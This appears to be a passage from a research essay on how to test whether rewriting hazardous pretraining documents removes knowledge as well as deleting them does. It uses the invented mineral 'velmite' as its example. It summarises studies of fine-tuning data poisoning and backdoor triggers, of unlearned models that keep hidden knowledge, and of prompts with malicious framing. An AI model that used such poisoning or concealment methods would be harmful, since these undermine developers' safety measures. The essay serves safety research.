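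Training on detail-removing text in both frames helps show whether the warning hides facts or lowers scores for another reason. Suppose the warning lowers a model's score by 8 points when the facts are present and by 7 points when they are absent. Then the warning has hardly hidden any facts and has mostly made the model worse at answering questions on the subject, or less willing to answer them.

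### Why a plain paraphrase belongs in the design

Research on poisoned training data shows how misleading a result can be without a paraphrase arm. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) studied attackers who slip harmful examples into a developer's fine-tuning data. As a defence, a model rewrote every example before training.

One experiment used 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious, and compared several instructions to the rewriting model. These included a plain request to paraphrase, a safety prompt to remove any malicious intent, and the same safety prompt with three similar harmless texts to imitate. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests.

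| Model | Before the attack | No rewriting | Paraphrase | Safety prompt | Safety prompt and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.7% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 54.1% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 72.0% | 73.3% | 49.2% | 33.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% | 58.0% | 64.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.3% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 34.5% |

Paraphrasing had no effect on the two Llama models. In the two Qwen models, a plain paraphrase lowered compliance by 13 and 17 points, while the safety prompt lowered it by only about 5 or 6. Someone who had tested only the safety prompt on the Qwen models would have credited the drop to its instruction to remove malicious intent.

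The pattern was different for backdoor attacks, in which the harmful examples contain a trigger phrase that later sets off the bad behaviour. On average across the four models, paraphrasing lowered the success rate from 74.6% to 41.0%, and the safety prompt lowered it to 40.2%. This is probably because almost any rewording breaks up an exact trigger phrase. Rewording is less likely to remove a soaking time, because a model can learn it from any sentence that states it.

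These experiments measured compliance after fine-tuning, so they don't show which facts a model learns from rewritten text, but their methods are still useful. Halloran and Bhatt used the same rewriting model for every prompt and had it always choose the most probable next token, so that random sampling didn't add to the differences. They also chose a rewriting model that had been altered to stop it refusing. This matters with hazardous documents because a refusal in place of a rewrite in effect deletes the document.

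Other choices would be a problem in a study of knowledge. The researchers required terse answers in the safety prompt and limited every rewrite to 256 tokens, so a rewrite could lose details just because it had to be short, regardless of the safety instructions. Content from the harmless examples might also leak into the rewrites.

### Filling the missing 0.4 billion tokens

Rewrites are often shorter than their originals, which leaves the arms with different amounts of text. Suppose the corpus has 100 billion tokens and the filter flags 1 billion of them. If the rewrites are 40% shorter, the rewriting arm loses 0.4 billion tokens, while the deletion arm loses the full 1 billion.

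Experimenters can deal with the 0.4 billion in several ways, and each one changes something besides the rewriting.

| What to do about the gap | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Leave it | The model gets 0.4% less training |
| Repeat harmless pages from the corpus | The model sees some harmless text twice |
| Add new harmless pages | The model learns other things, and the new pages may include hazardous ones that the filter missed |
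| Add harmless pages on neighbouring subjects | The model learns background that may help it guess the answers |
| Repeat the rewrites | The model sees each surviving fact 1.67 times as often |
| Write more versions of the same pages | The model sees each fact more often and in more varied wording |
| Ask for longer rewrites | The rewriting model pads the text and may add facts |

Leaving a gap of 0.4 billion tokens in 100 billion would hardly affect a model's general ability. But filling it by repeating the 0.6 billion tokens of rewrites gives the model two thirds more practice on the facts the test covers. If rewriting then looks worse than deletion, the repetition may be part of the reason.

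The best replacement for deleted documents is therefore text unrelated to the hazardous subject. *Deep Ignorance* filled one of its gaps with harmless biology documents, which would make a comparison with rewriting less clear.

New harmless pages seem the safest filler, if the experimenters set them aside in advance and run them through the same filter. The deletion arm needs a billion tokens of them. The rewriting arm should take its 0.4 billion from that billion, so that the two arms differ only in the other 0.6 billion tokens, where the rewriting arm has rewrites instead of filler. The experimenters need to calculate the amount of filler separately for each rewriting arm, since a rewrite that drops details will probably be shorter than one that keeps them.

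The arm with rewritten harmless text should also contain 0.6 billion machine-written tokens. If rewriting shortens harmless pages at the same rate, the experimenters would need to rewrite a billion tokens of them. They should use the same rewriting model and mix of formats as in the other arms.

A faithful rewrite with 40% fewer tokens states the same facts in less text, so an experiment can't equalise both the number of facts and the number of tokens on the subject. It makes more sense to equalise the facts and the total length of training, because the test measures knowledge of those facts.

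### How often the model meets each fact

Matching the total number of tokens doesn't guarantee that each fact appears equally often in the training data. If the soaking time appears on five original pages, it should appear on five pages in each faithful arm. This requires one rewrite for each flagged page, including each copy of a duplicated page. A developer might well make ten rewrites of every page, but that is a different treatment and needs its own arm.

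*Similar Models Learn Differently* shows a good way to check whether repetition explains a result. The researchers made six copies of a partly trained model with about a billion weights and continued pretraining each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics or safety text. All six then went through the same later training, and the researchers measured how much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests each model lost during the last stage.

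The model trained on safety text lost less than the one trained on web pages. But there were only 219 million tokens of safety text, so the researchers had gone through it 2.3 times to reach 500 million, and the repetition might have caused the advantage. To find out, they trained another model on a single pass through the text and repeated the later training with three random seeds.

On XSTest, a set of test requests, refusals fell by 51.2 percentage points after web text, 35.7 after the repeated safety text and 35.3 after the single pass. On AdvBench, another set, they fell by 11.8, 7.2 and 7.9 points. Repetition therefore explains little of the safety text's advantage over web text.

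This control has a small flaw, because the single pass was also a shorter run. If the advantage had disappeared, either less repetition or less training could have been the cause. The advantage survived both changes, so the conclusion is fairly safe. A stricter control would add 281 million tokens of web text before the safety text to make the runs equally long.

If one arm of a rewriting experiment repeats its text and another doesn't, the experiment should include the same kind of check. The result for refusals may not apply to facts, because models often need to see a fact many times before they can recall it.

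### When the model meets each fact

Each rewrite should appear at the same point in training as the original it replaces. Rewrites added all together at the end, perhaps for convenience, could have more influence than originals scattered through the corpus.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* also shows how much the order of training data can matter. The researchers trained two models on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. During later training, refusals on XSTest fell by 34.8 points when the safety text had come last and by 50.7 points when it had come first, which is about as much as without any safety text.

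In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) keep the order fixed by starting from a saved copy of a partly trained model, changing only the documents they want to study, and repeating the next stretch of training with everything else in its original order. Even when they changed nothing, repeated runs gave slightly different results, which they attribute to noise from splitting the work across many chips. Each arm therefore still needs several runs, even with a fixed order and starting point.

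Saved copies can also greatly reduce the computing time the experiment needs. One full run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 hours of chip time, so seven would take about 109,000. In the 100-billion-token example, experimenters could train a single model on 90 billion tokens without any flagged documents, then train seven copies of it in different ways for another 10 billion tokens each. That takes 160 billion tokens of training instead of 700 billion.

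The disadvantage of this design is that the result applies only to hazardous text that arrives late and in concentrated form. The billion flagged tokens would make up 10% of the last stretch, compared with 1% of the whole corpus. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the benefit of the same 500 million tokens of safety text fell from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training to about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. This design is good for finding out whether the arms differ, but the most important arms should then be run in full to check the size of the difference.

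### Better writing and rehearsed questions

Developers often rewrite web pages to make them clearer, which may help a model learn more from them. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), a large model works out the purpose of a page and the steps needed to achieve it, then writes an improved version. A model trained on a recipe rewritten this way could learn more than one trained on the original.

Comparing the faithful neutral paraphrase with the originals shows how much the improved writing matters, though it can't separate the effect of clarity from the other effects of rewording. *Recycling the Web* also discards rewrites that a quality classifier scores poorly. An experiment on rewriting should skip this step, because if the classifier scored neutral text higher than warnings, the two arms would end up with different facts.

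Machine-written text might also affect a model in ways unrelated to the hazardous subject. One branch in *Similar Models Learn Differently* trained on machine-written educational text with no special focus on safety. It kept some of the protection against losing refusals that the model trained on safety text had, though not on every test. After the later training, the two models' overall refusal rates were statistically indistinguishable. With three seeds, this is weak evidence that the two were equal, but the result is a good reason to include an arm with rewritten harmless text.

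Some formats come close to training the model on the test, as questions and answers did for Allen-Zhu and Li. If the cautionary rewrites include questions like "How long did people soak it?" and the neutral paraphrases don't, the difference in format could cancel out the effect of the warning. Both frames should therefore use the same formats in the same proportions. The main arms should avoid questions, and a separate arm can include them to measure their effect.

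A model may also do better just because it has had more practice answering questions of any kind. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice fine-tuning to check for this, and the same method would work here as long as every arm gets it and the questions go through the filter first.

Finally, the experimenters should test all the models on unrelated facts from documents that no arm has changed. Nadkarni and colleagues did this and found little change in what the models knew about facts they hadn't targeted. If the arms differ on such facts, something other than the hazardous documents is affecting the scores.

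### Documents that the filter misses

A filter that misses too many documents can make rewriting look as good as deletion when neither works. Suppose 100 pages give the soaking time and the filter catches 98. The other two stay in every model's training data. If two pages are enough to teach a model the soaking time, all seven models will know it, regardless of what was done with the other 98.

The deletion arm must therefore clearly beat the originals arm, meaning that the model trained after deletion knows less. Until it does, a comparison between deletion and rewriting has no meaning. Let $U$ be the test score of the model trained on the originals, $D$ the score after deletion and $R$ the score after rewriting. The share of the removable knowledge that rewriting leaves behind is

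$$\frac{R - D}{U - D}$$

If a model scores 60% when trained on the original documents, 26% when they are deleted and 45% when they are rewritten, rewriting leaves 19/34, or 56%, of the knowledge that deletion removes. If the scores are 60%, 58% and 59%, rewriting is only one point worse than deletion but still leaves half of that knowledge, and a slight change in any score would change that share greatly. The model trained on the originals must also score well above guessing, or there is little or nothing for either method to remove.

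One filter that Chen and colleagues tried would have made any comparison impossible, because deleting the pages it flagged didn't lower the score on hazardous questions.

It can also be hard to identify all the documents that teach a fact. Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of France. They removed all documents from the latest stretch of training that mentioned both halves of the fact (here "Paris" and "France"), replaced them with unrelated documents, and trained again. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer.

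Learning stopped completely only when all documents that mentioned either half of a fact were removed, which was between 17% and 44% of the documents. Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from earlier training, which was left unchanged. Even so, a filter that catches every page that explicitly states a fact may leave enough for the model to learn it.

Experimenters can reduce the problem by searching the unflagged text for the key terms in each test question. For "How long must velmite soak?", they would look for pages that mention both velmite and soaking. They could then report results separately for facts with no remaining mentions and facts with many. They should choose which questions to use before anyone sees the scores, so that nobody can pick the ones that favour one method.

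Experimenters can also plant invented facts in a known number of documents. No other document will mention these facts, so the experimenters can control how many mentions the filter misses. They might plant some facts in 5 documents and others in 50, and leave a tenth of the documents unflagged. This would show how quickly missed documents make the arms look alike. Invented facts can't replace the real subject, though, because nothing else in the corpus helps a model work them out.

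Adding active suppression wouldn't remove the need for these checks. *DETER* points out that the documents a filter misses are also absent from the text used for suppression. Suppression can counteract those documents only if its effect spreads beyond that text.

### Checking which facts the rewrites contain

Asking a model to rewrite a document faithfully doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) inserted claims, such as that one carmaker is better than another, into web pages and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the pages in the style of Wikipedia. The claims survived in 65.3% of 300 documents. Strings of random characters inserted into other pages survived in 1.2%.

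The claims were unrelated to the rest of the page, so the rewriting model may have dropped them as irrelevant. It would probably keep a recipe more often if the recipe were the page's main subject. But if faithful rewrites kept a soaking time in only 65% of cases, five pages would give the trained model about three mentions instead of five, and the faithful-rewrite arm would partly test the effect of removing details.

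Experimenters should therefore audit a random sample of the rewrites before they pay for any training. The audit has four steps:

1. Split each original into single facts.
2. Check which of these facts the rewrite still contains.
3. Split the rewrite into single facts too.
4. Check which of those facts are missing from the original, and so must have come from the rewriting model.

A language model can do much of the splitting. *FactReasoner* (2025) prompts a model to write statements that each contain one piece of information and make sense alone, with names in place of pronouns. The prompt also includes a rule against adding anything or correcting mistakes in the text. That rule is useful here because if the model corrected a wrong soaking time, its statements would no longer show what the original page taught. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) uses separate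 steps to split sentences, supply missing context, and remove irrelevant or duplicate facts.

For the velmite page and its two rewrites from the beginning, an audit would find the following.

| Facts | Original | Faithful rewrite | Detail-removing rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless facts (grey, from the Hask hills, keeps bread fresh) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Details of the recipe (such as the juice, the nine hours and the 41 °C) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
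| The fact that velmite can glow | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Added facts (glowing velmite can blind you, and people have made it) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The audit should count hazardous and harmless facts separately and list which of the tested facts survive, because an average over all the facts would be misleading. The detail-removing rewrite keeps 4 of the 13 original facts, or 31%, but none of the recipe. Another rewrite could keep 12 of the 13 and lose only the nine-hour figure, which might be the detail that matters most.

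The warning about blindness also adds information that isn't in the original page. So the cautionary and neutral arms can't have exactly the same content, even if both keep every original fact. The simplest remedy is to exclude from the test anything that appears only in a warning.

Other additions are harder to notice. In the printed example from Maini and colleagues, the rewrite of a page about a lynching has a child describe people hanging from trees. The original doesn't mention trees, so the rewriting model must have added them. Tests with invented facts won't show whether the model adds hazardous details in this way, because it wasn't trained on facts that the experimenters have just made up. The audit therefore has to include documents about the real proxy subject.

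Automatic splitting makes mistakes too. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) compared the output of several methods with facts that people had written by hand, and the best method reached an F1 score of 81.8 out of 100. The score measures overlap in wording, so part of the shortfall may come from harmless differences in phrasing. *ReqGenX* (2026), which split up old software specifications, found that for most combinations of model and dataset, fewer than 3% of the resulting statements lacked support in the source, though the models sometimes left information out.

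Omissions are the more serious error in this audit. If the splitting model tends to skip exact numbers, it will leave the nine hours off the list, and nobody will check whether the rewritten document still includes that figure. People who know the subject should therefore list the facts by hand for part of the sample and compare their list with the automatic one.

The experimenters should set the pass criteria in advance, for example by requiring the faithful arms to keep at least 95% of the tested hazardous facts and the detail-removing arms to keep no more than 1%. The two faithful arms also need to keep nearly the same facts as each other, because a model rewriting a document as a warning may leave out more details. A comparison meant to isolate the effect of the frame would then also measure the effect of missing information.

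If the rewrites fail, the experimenters can change the prompt and generate new ones, which takes far less compute than repeating the training. If a few facts still remain in one frame but not the other, the experimenters should drop the questions about those facts from the main test for every arm, including the two deletion arms.

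## How can a test measure what a model knows, whatever the framing of its training text?

Suppose a model trained on cautionary rewrites gives the wrong soaking time for velmite. It may never have learned that the correct time is nine hours, which is the outcome deletion aims for. But it may instead have learned from the warnings to decline or hedge, or it may give the right time only after text that resembles a lesson. In the last two cases, the recipe is still in the weights. Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what a model knows, because a model can often pick the right option without knowing the fact.

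### Right answers without the question

A model can score well above chance on WMDP-Bio without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, only 7 points below what their unfiltered model scored on the full test. When they gave three large public models the four options without the question, the models got 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% right, about twice what guessing would give.

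The models might have seen the test during training, but this is unlikely for at least one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, whose reported training data ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, saw the same behaviour on other tests. They tried four models on three tests, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the options alone were enough to beat a simple baseline, by up to 33 points. They found no evidence that memorization alone explained this, and the models could sometimes work out the missing question from the options.

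A model that infers a question from its answer options isn't necessarily cheating. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, a tool for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, give the example of the options "styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can". A model could choose the soda can because it is the only option related to drinks, or it could infer that the question is about recycling and choose the can for the right reason. The tool counts only the first case as a flaw.

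The same ambiguity affects hazardous subjects. If one option is a true statement about viruses and the other three are false, a model that knows virology can pick the true one without seeing the question, and its success reflects knowledge.

Shortcuts may matter less than these results suggest. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) tested 12 models on 820 questions designed to expose reliance on the options. Given both the question and the options, the models did not seem to rely on shortcuts. But these were common-sense questions, which models can usually answer from knowledge. A model trained without the hazardous documents has little to use except the options, so shortcuts could account for much more of its score.

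### Two repaired versions of the test

O'Brien and colleagues made two smaller tests from WMDP-Bio. The first, the *robust set*, keeps 868 of the 1,273 questions. They dropped the other 405 because all three large models had answered them correctly from the options alone. If the models had been guessing at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 of the 1,273 questions.

| Model | All 1,273 questions | The 405 dropped | The 868 kept |
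|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The robust set is safer, but it leaves out many questions that probably did measure knowledge. Deletion lowered scores on the dropped questions by 24 points with the strong filter and 17 with the weak one, compared with about 9 points on the questions that stayed. If the models had been choosing answers by length alone, deleting biology documents would hardly have changed those scores.

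The repair is also incomplete, because a question stays in the set if even one of the three models failed to answer it from the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that these cues can remain after a test is cleaned. Models prompted with only the options do worse on GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of the common-sense test HellaSwag, than on the original. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model to answer from the options alone, it got 93% on the cleaned version and 87% on the original. They also suspect that wrong options written by language models make the problem worse. Researchers who use a model to write a new test for a rewriting experiment should therefore check how well a model can answer it from the options alone.

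The second test, the *cloze set*, doesn't show the model a list of options. The experimenters put each of the four answers after the question in turn, and compute the average log-probability that the model gives to the answer's tokens:

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Here $q$ is the question and $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the tokens of the answer. The answer with the highest $s$ counts as the model's choice. Dividing by $n$ stops long answers from losing just because they have more tokens. Some questions make no sense in this format, for example when one option is "both A and C". O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to find 197 of these and kept the other 1,076 questions.

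The cloze set must still contain at least 208 of the questions dropped from the robust set, so the two tests differ in their questions as well as their format.

A low score could also mean that a model is unfamiliar with the test. O'Brien and colleagues gave two of their models practice with multiple-choice questions, but this hardly changed the gap between them. They attribute the small effect to the annealing text, which already included 8.4 billion tokens of instructions and questions in many formats. Yet the same practice raised scores on the reading test LAMBADA by 8 to 10 points, so familiarity can matter a lot on some tests. Checking for it matters more with rewriting than with deletion, because rewriting documents as lessons and conversations can change how much practice a model gets at answering questions.

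### Correcting for guesses

Raw accuracy makes the effect of deletion look smaller than it is, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. If guessing succeeds with probability $c$, its expected accuracy is $A = k + (1-k)c$, so

$$k = \frac{A - c}{1 - c}$$

To compare a treated model with an untreated one, we divide one $k$ by the other. The term $1-c$ cancels, which leaves the share of knowledge that survives:

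$$\frac{A_{\text{treated}} - c}{A_{\text{untreated}} - c}$$

Chen and colleagues use this formula, which is how a drop of only 2.9 points came to count as a loss of one third. Applied to the four filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, the same formula gives these losses:

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Knowledge lost, multiple choice | Knowledge lost, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Blocklist (the strong filter) | 42% | 105% |
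| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier (the weak filter) | 50% | 84% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 43% | 93% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 35% | 98% |

The 105% means the model scored slightly below guessing. All these percentages are imprecise because dividing by a small margin magnifies any error. With 868 questions, the 50% could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

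The formula also assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If cues in the options let a model with no relevant knowledge score 34%, then the weak-filter model, which scored 34.0%, may have lost all of that knowledge, in which case the 50% is far too low. For comparing rewriting with deletion, the earlier measure $(R-D)/(U-D)$ is less affected by this problem, because a cue that adds the same number of points to every arm cancels out.

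### Why the two formats disagree

Deletion removed a bit less than half of the knowledge as measured by the multiple-choice test, but nearly all of it as measured by the cloze test. The two formats are probably biased in different directions. A list of options can raise the score of a model that knows only enough to rule out the implausible ones.

The cloze format has the opposite fault, because the model must give the test's exact wording of the right answer a higher probability than any wrong answer. If the right answer is written as "for a period of nine hours" in the test but "nine hours" in the documents, the odd phrasing may lower its probability below that of a smoothly worded wrong answer. This matters less in multiple choice, where all the wordings appear in the prompt before the model answers.

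Results for public models suggest that the test format can change which model seems to know more. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher than Tulu-3 8B on the robust set (64.6% vs. 61.4%) but lower on the cloze set (46.3% vs. 49.8%). Both are fine-tuned versions of the same pretrained model, so they probably know much the same biology. The differences are small enough that chance may have contributed, but either way, a 3-point gap in one format is weak evidence of a difference in knowledge.

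The true loss in *Deep Ignorance* is therefore probably between half and nearly all. An experiment on rewriting should ask the same questions in both formats, so that the choice of questions can't cause a difference between the results.

Experimenters can also use the probabilities to detect learning that a count of right answers would miss. Suppose training on rewrites raises the probability of the correct answer, "nine hours", from 2% to 10%, while the wrong answer "one hour" stays at 15%. The model has learned something, but its accuracy hasn't changed. For this reason *DETER* scores its models by the log-probability of the correct answer given the question, which is more informative for small models whose accuracy is near chance.

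This measure has a weakness of its own. A model that has read a lot of text about velmite may find every answer about velmite more probable, including the false ones. It is safer to subtract the average for the wrong answers:

$$m = s(a_{\text{correct}}) - \frac{1}{3} \sum_{j=1}^{3} s(a_{\text{wrong},\,j})$$

If the wrong answers are "two hours", "five hours" and "six hours", $m$ should rise only if the model learns the fact, because familiarity with the subject should raise all four scores about equally.

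### Asking for one fact in several frames

None of these corrections helps if a model knows the soaking time but produces it only in certain contexts. Research on unlearning shows that asking in only one way can be very misleading. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) found two models that scored nearly the same on direct biology questions, 25% and 26%, but scored 28% and 60% under the most effective of several other ways of asking.

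For rewriting, the obvious approach is to ask for each fact in several frames, including the one that the rewrites used.

| Frame | Question |
|---|---|
| Neutral | How long must velmite soak before it will glow? |
| Educational | Today's lesson is about velmite. How long must it soak before it will glow? |
| Cautionary | Glowing velmite can blind you, so never try to make it. How long must velmite soak before it will glow? |
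| Malicious | I want to blind my neighbour with velmite. How long must it soak before it will glow? |

The correct answer is always nine hours. Here is what three arms might score with four options per question. The numbers are invented.

| Frame of the question | Deletion | Detail-removing cautionary rewrites | Faithful cautionary rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Educational | 25% | 26% | 45% |
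| Cautionary | 26% | 27% | 52% |
| Malicious | 24% | 24% | 28% |

Faithful rewriting looks 8 points worse than deletion on neutral questions and 26 points worse on cautionary ones. The wording of the cautionary questions can't explain the extra points, because the same wording added only one point after deletion. The model must have stored facts that it doesn't produce in response to neutral questions.

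A score of 25% in every frame doesn't show that a model knows nothing, because nobody may have found the frame that brings the answer out. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes earlier work that treats a language model's answers to any questioning as only a lower bound on what it knows. That is a reason to compare the arms by their best frame. But the highest of four noisy scores tends to be too high, so experimenters should choose the best frame on half of the questions and report the score on the other half.

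Questions with a malicious framing need separate treatment because they measure willingness to answer as much as knowledge. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test of such questions, WMDP-evil, for *TokenBuncher*, a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning. They had a language model rewrite WMDP questions to give the person asking a malicious purpose while keeping the correct answer the same. For example, a question about the most secure encryption for an office Wi-Fi network becomes a question from someone who has broken into an embassy's network and wants to stay hidden. They then had the questions reworded again to make the bad intentions more explicit, and kept only those that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged.

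Three ordinary chat models scored between 14.6% and 16.5% on WMDP-evil, well below chance, presumably because they refused many of the questions. One of them rose from 15.0% to 65.3% after fine-tuning that weakened its refusals.

A score well below chance is therefore a useful warning sign. Experimenters should count refusals separately from wrong answers, or compare the probabilities of the four options so that the model cannot refuse. Testing the base models before any refusal training also helps.

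### Words that set off a refusal

A single word, like a frame, can hide what a model knows. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning tests, took harmless multiple-choice questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the text an unlearning method had trained a model to forget. The unlearned model's accuracy fell by 28% across all subjects. The original model generally did better after the swap, probably because the new option was easy to rule out.

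A model trained on warnings about glowing velmite could react similarly to the word "glowing". To check, experimenters can ask the harmless question "What does velmite keep from going stale?" with and without "a glowing stone" among the wrong options. If adding the phrase lowers the score of the model trained on rewrites but not the score of the model trained after deletion, then some of the first model's failures on hazardous questions probably also come from its reaction to the word.

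*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tries three ways to get around such reactions. The researchers replaced technical jargon with everyday words, on the theory that the jargon made the model refuse. They left the subject's name out of the prompt because including it led to more refusals. They also put five answered questions from other subjects before the real one to encourage the model to answer. These few-shot prompts would suit a rewriting experiment, as long as every arm gets the same examples and no example contains a tested fact.

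A question in everyday words can be easier or harder for a model than a technical one, depending on how the model learned the fact. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied how firmly models believe false facts after fine-tuning on invented documents. Rewriting the documents in lay language weakened the belief somewhat, most clearly on a test that presented the model with highly technical text. A parent-child conversation about velmite would also be in lay language, so a model trained on it may know more than technical questions reveal. Each fact therefore needs both a plain and a technical version of its question.

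The same study found that the apparent credibility of the documents made little difference to how well the models learned from them. This slightly weakens the case for rewriting, because it suggests that models learn facts mostly regardless of the kind of text that states them. A warning differs from an unreliable source, though, because if anything it implies that the recipe is true.

### Looking for the fact inside the model

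If a model never expresses a fact in any frame, its internal activity may still contain it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give a definition of knowledge that covers both cases. Take every pair of one correct and one plausible wrong answer to a question, and score each answer by some method. Then

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

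If "nine hours" scores higher than "one hour", "two hours" and "a week" but lower than "a day", $K$ is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. A model has *hidden knowledge* if scores based on its internal activity give a higher average $K$ than any scores based on the probabilities it assigns to words.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three public chat models on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and scored each answer in several ways, including the probability the model gave it and the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether it was correct. For an internal score, they trained a *probe*, a linear classifier that predicts from the model's activity whether an answer is right.

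The probe found 40% more knowledge on average than the other methods did. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. These were ordinary facts that nobody had tried to suppress. So a model trained on rewrites may know the soaking time even if it fails to produce it in 1,000 attempts. The difference was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, so experimenters can't apply a standard correction to other models.

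A well-known flaw of probes is that the classifier may learn the task itself instead of reading what the model knows. For instance, it might learn that correct soaking times tend to be odd numbers. The survey on explainable AI cites work in which probes did about as well on meaningless baseline representations as on those of a real language model.

A rewriting experiment has a good control for this, since the model trained after deletion shouldn't know the soaking time. The experimenters can train a separate probe for each arm on the same harmless facts, then apply it to the hazardous ones. Anything the probe seems to find in the deletion arm comes from guesswork or from documents the filter missed. Only what it finds beyond that level in the rewriting arm is a sign of knowledge left by the rewrites. Fine-tuning can also bring out knowledge that questions miss, but it changes the model.

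### Planting facts with a known history

When a test covers a real subject, experimenters rarely know the source of an answer, since the model may have learned it from any of dozens of documents. If they plant the facts themselves, they know which pages answer each question and what happened to those pages in each arm of the experiment.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) had GPT-4 write encyclopedia-style descriptions of things that don't exist, and inserted them during pretraining. It then tested the model with cloze questions at three levels of difficulty: some repeat a sentence from the planted text, some reword it, and some require the model to combine facts from different sentences. These levels are useful for studying rewriting because a model that can only finish a sentence it saw has learned much less than one that can combine the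 facts.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) provides the most convenient set for a large comparison, with 2,048 facts such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact comes with varied documents to add to the training data and separate multiple-choice questions. Models that had never seen the facts scored about as well as guessing, which shows that the questions can't be answered without learning the facts. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of times a fact appeared in training. Going from 1 to 10 appearances would therefore help about as much as going from 10 to 100, so an experiment should spread its facts over a range like 1, 4, 16 and 64 appearances.

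Experimenters can also design the test to rule out shortcuts. For each invented mineral, they draw the soaking time at random from "two hours", "five hours", "nine hours" and "twelve hours", and use the same four options in every question. The options then give a model no clue to the answer, because the correct one was chosen at random. If the deletion arm scores clearly above 25%, the planted facts must have leaked into its training data.

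How well a model learns a passage also depends on the amount of surrounding text. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of matched models, some trained on ordinary text and others on the same text with planted passages. The main experiment crosses two model sizes, 1 and 8 billion weights, with two amounts of training text, 100 and 500 billion tokens. It established that a model memorizes a planted passage less well when the passage is a smaller part of the training text, an effect called dilution. Five pages about velmite would thus teach a model more in a small experiment than in a full-sized corpus, so researchers should not use a small experiment to predict how much of a recipe a large model would retain.

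Tests that use planted facts also need questions that check for overlearning. A model that has read about nine-hour soaks might answer "nine hours" to any question about soaking. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tests for this by pairing each question about an invented fact with control questions about real things. If the planted fact is that an invented substance cures an invented disease, a control question is "What disease does penicillin cure?", and any answer passes except the invented disease. For velmite, a control question might be how long to soak dried beans.

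Running many experiments inside a single pretraining run, as *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) does, could greatly reduce the compute needed for the comparison. In one of that paper's experiments, the researchers planted four fictional texts and kept adjusting how often these appeared, so that the finished model would know them. The planted text never made up more than about 0.04% of the training data.

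In the same way, experimenters could invent 700 minerals and assign 100 at random to each of the seven treatments, all within one model. Differences between training runs would then affect every treatment equally. But the treatments could interfere with one another. If warnings about 100 minerals make the model cautious about all 700, the comparison will hide the effect of the frame. *Hubble* faced a similar risk because it planted several kinds of text in each model, so it trained three extra models with one kind each to check for interference. A single run with mixed treatments would be a good pilot, but the main comparison still needs a separate model for each treatment.

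## How do fine-tuning attacks tell missing knowledge from hidden knowledge?

If a model trained on rewritten documents never gives velmite's soaking time, however the question is phrased, an experimenter can fine-tune the model a little and ask again. If the model then scores better, the fine-tuning may have revealed a fact already in the weights, or it may have taught the model that fact. Rewriting left the knowledge in place only in the first case.

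An attack that trains the model on the velmite recipe can't distinguish missing knowledge from hidden knowledge, because the model could learn the answer from the attack text. The long attack in *Deep Ignorance* had this problem, since many test questions came from the papers used in the attack.

### Train on some facts and test on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that does separate them. They wanted to know whether unlearning methods erase facts or only make them harder to reach, and they began by defining removal. Take a question such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948. Unlearning has removed the fact only if, apart from chance, the weights would have come out the same had the answer been 1949. In symbols,

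$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

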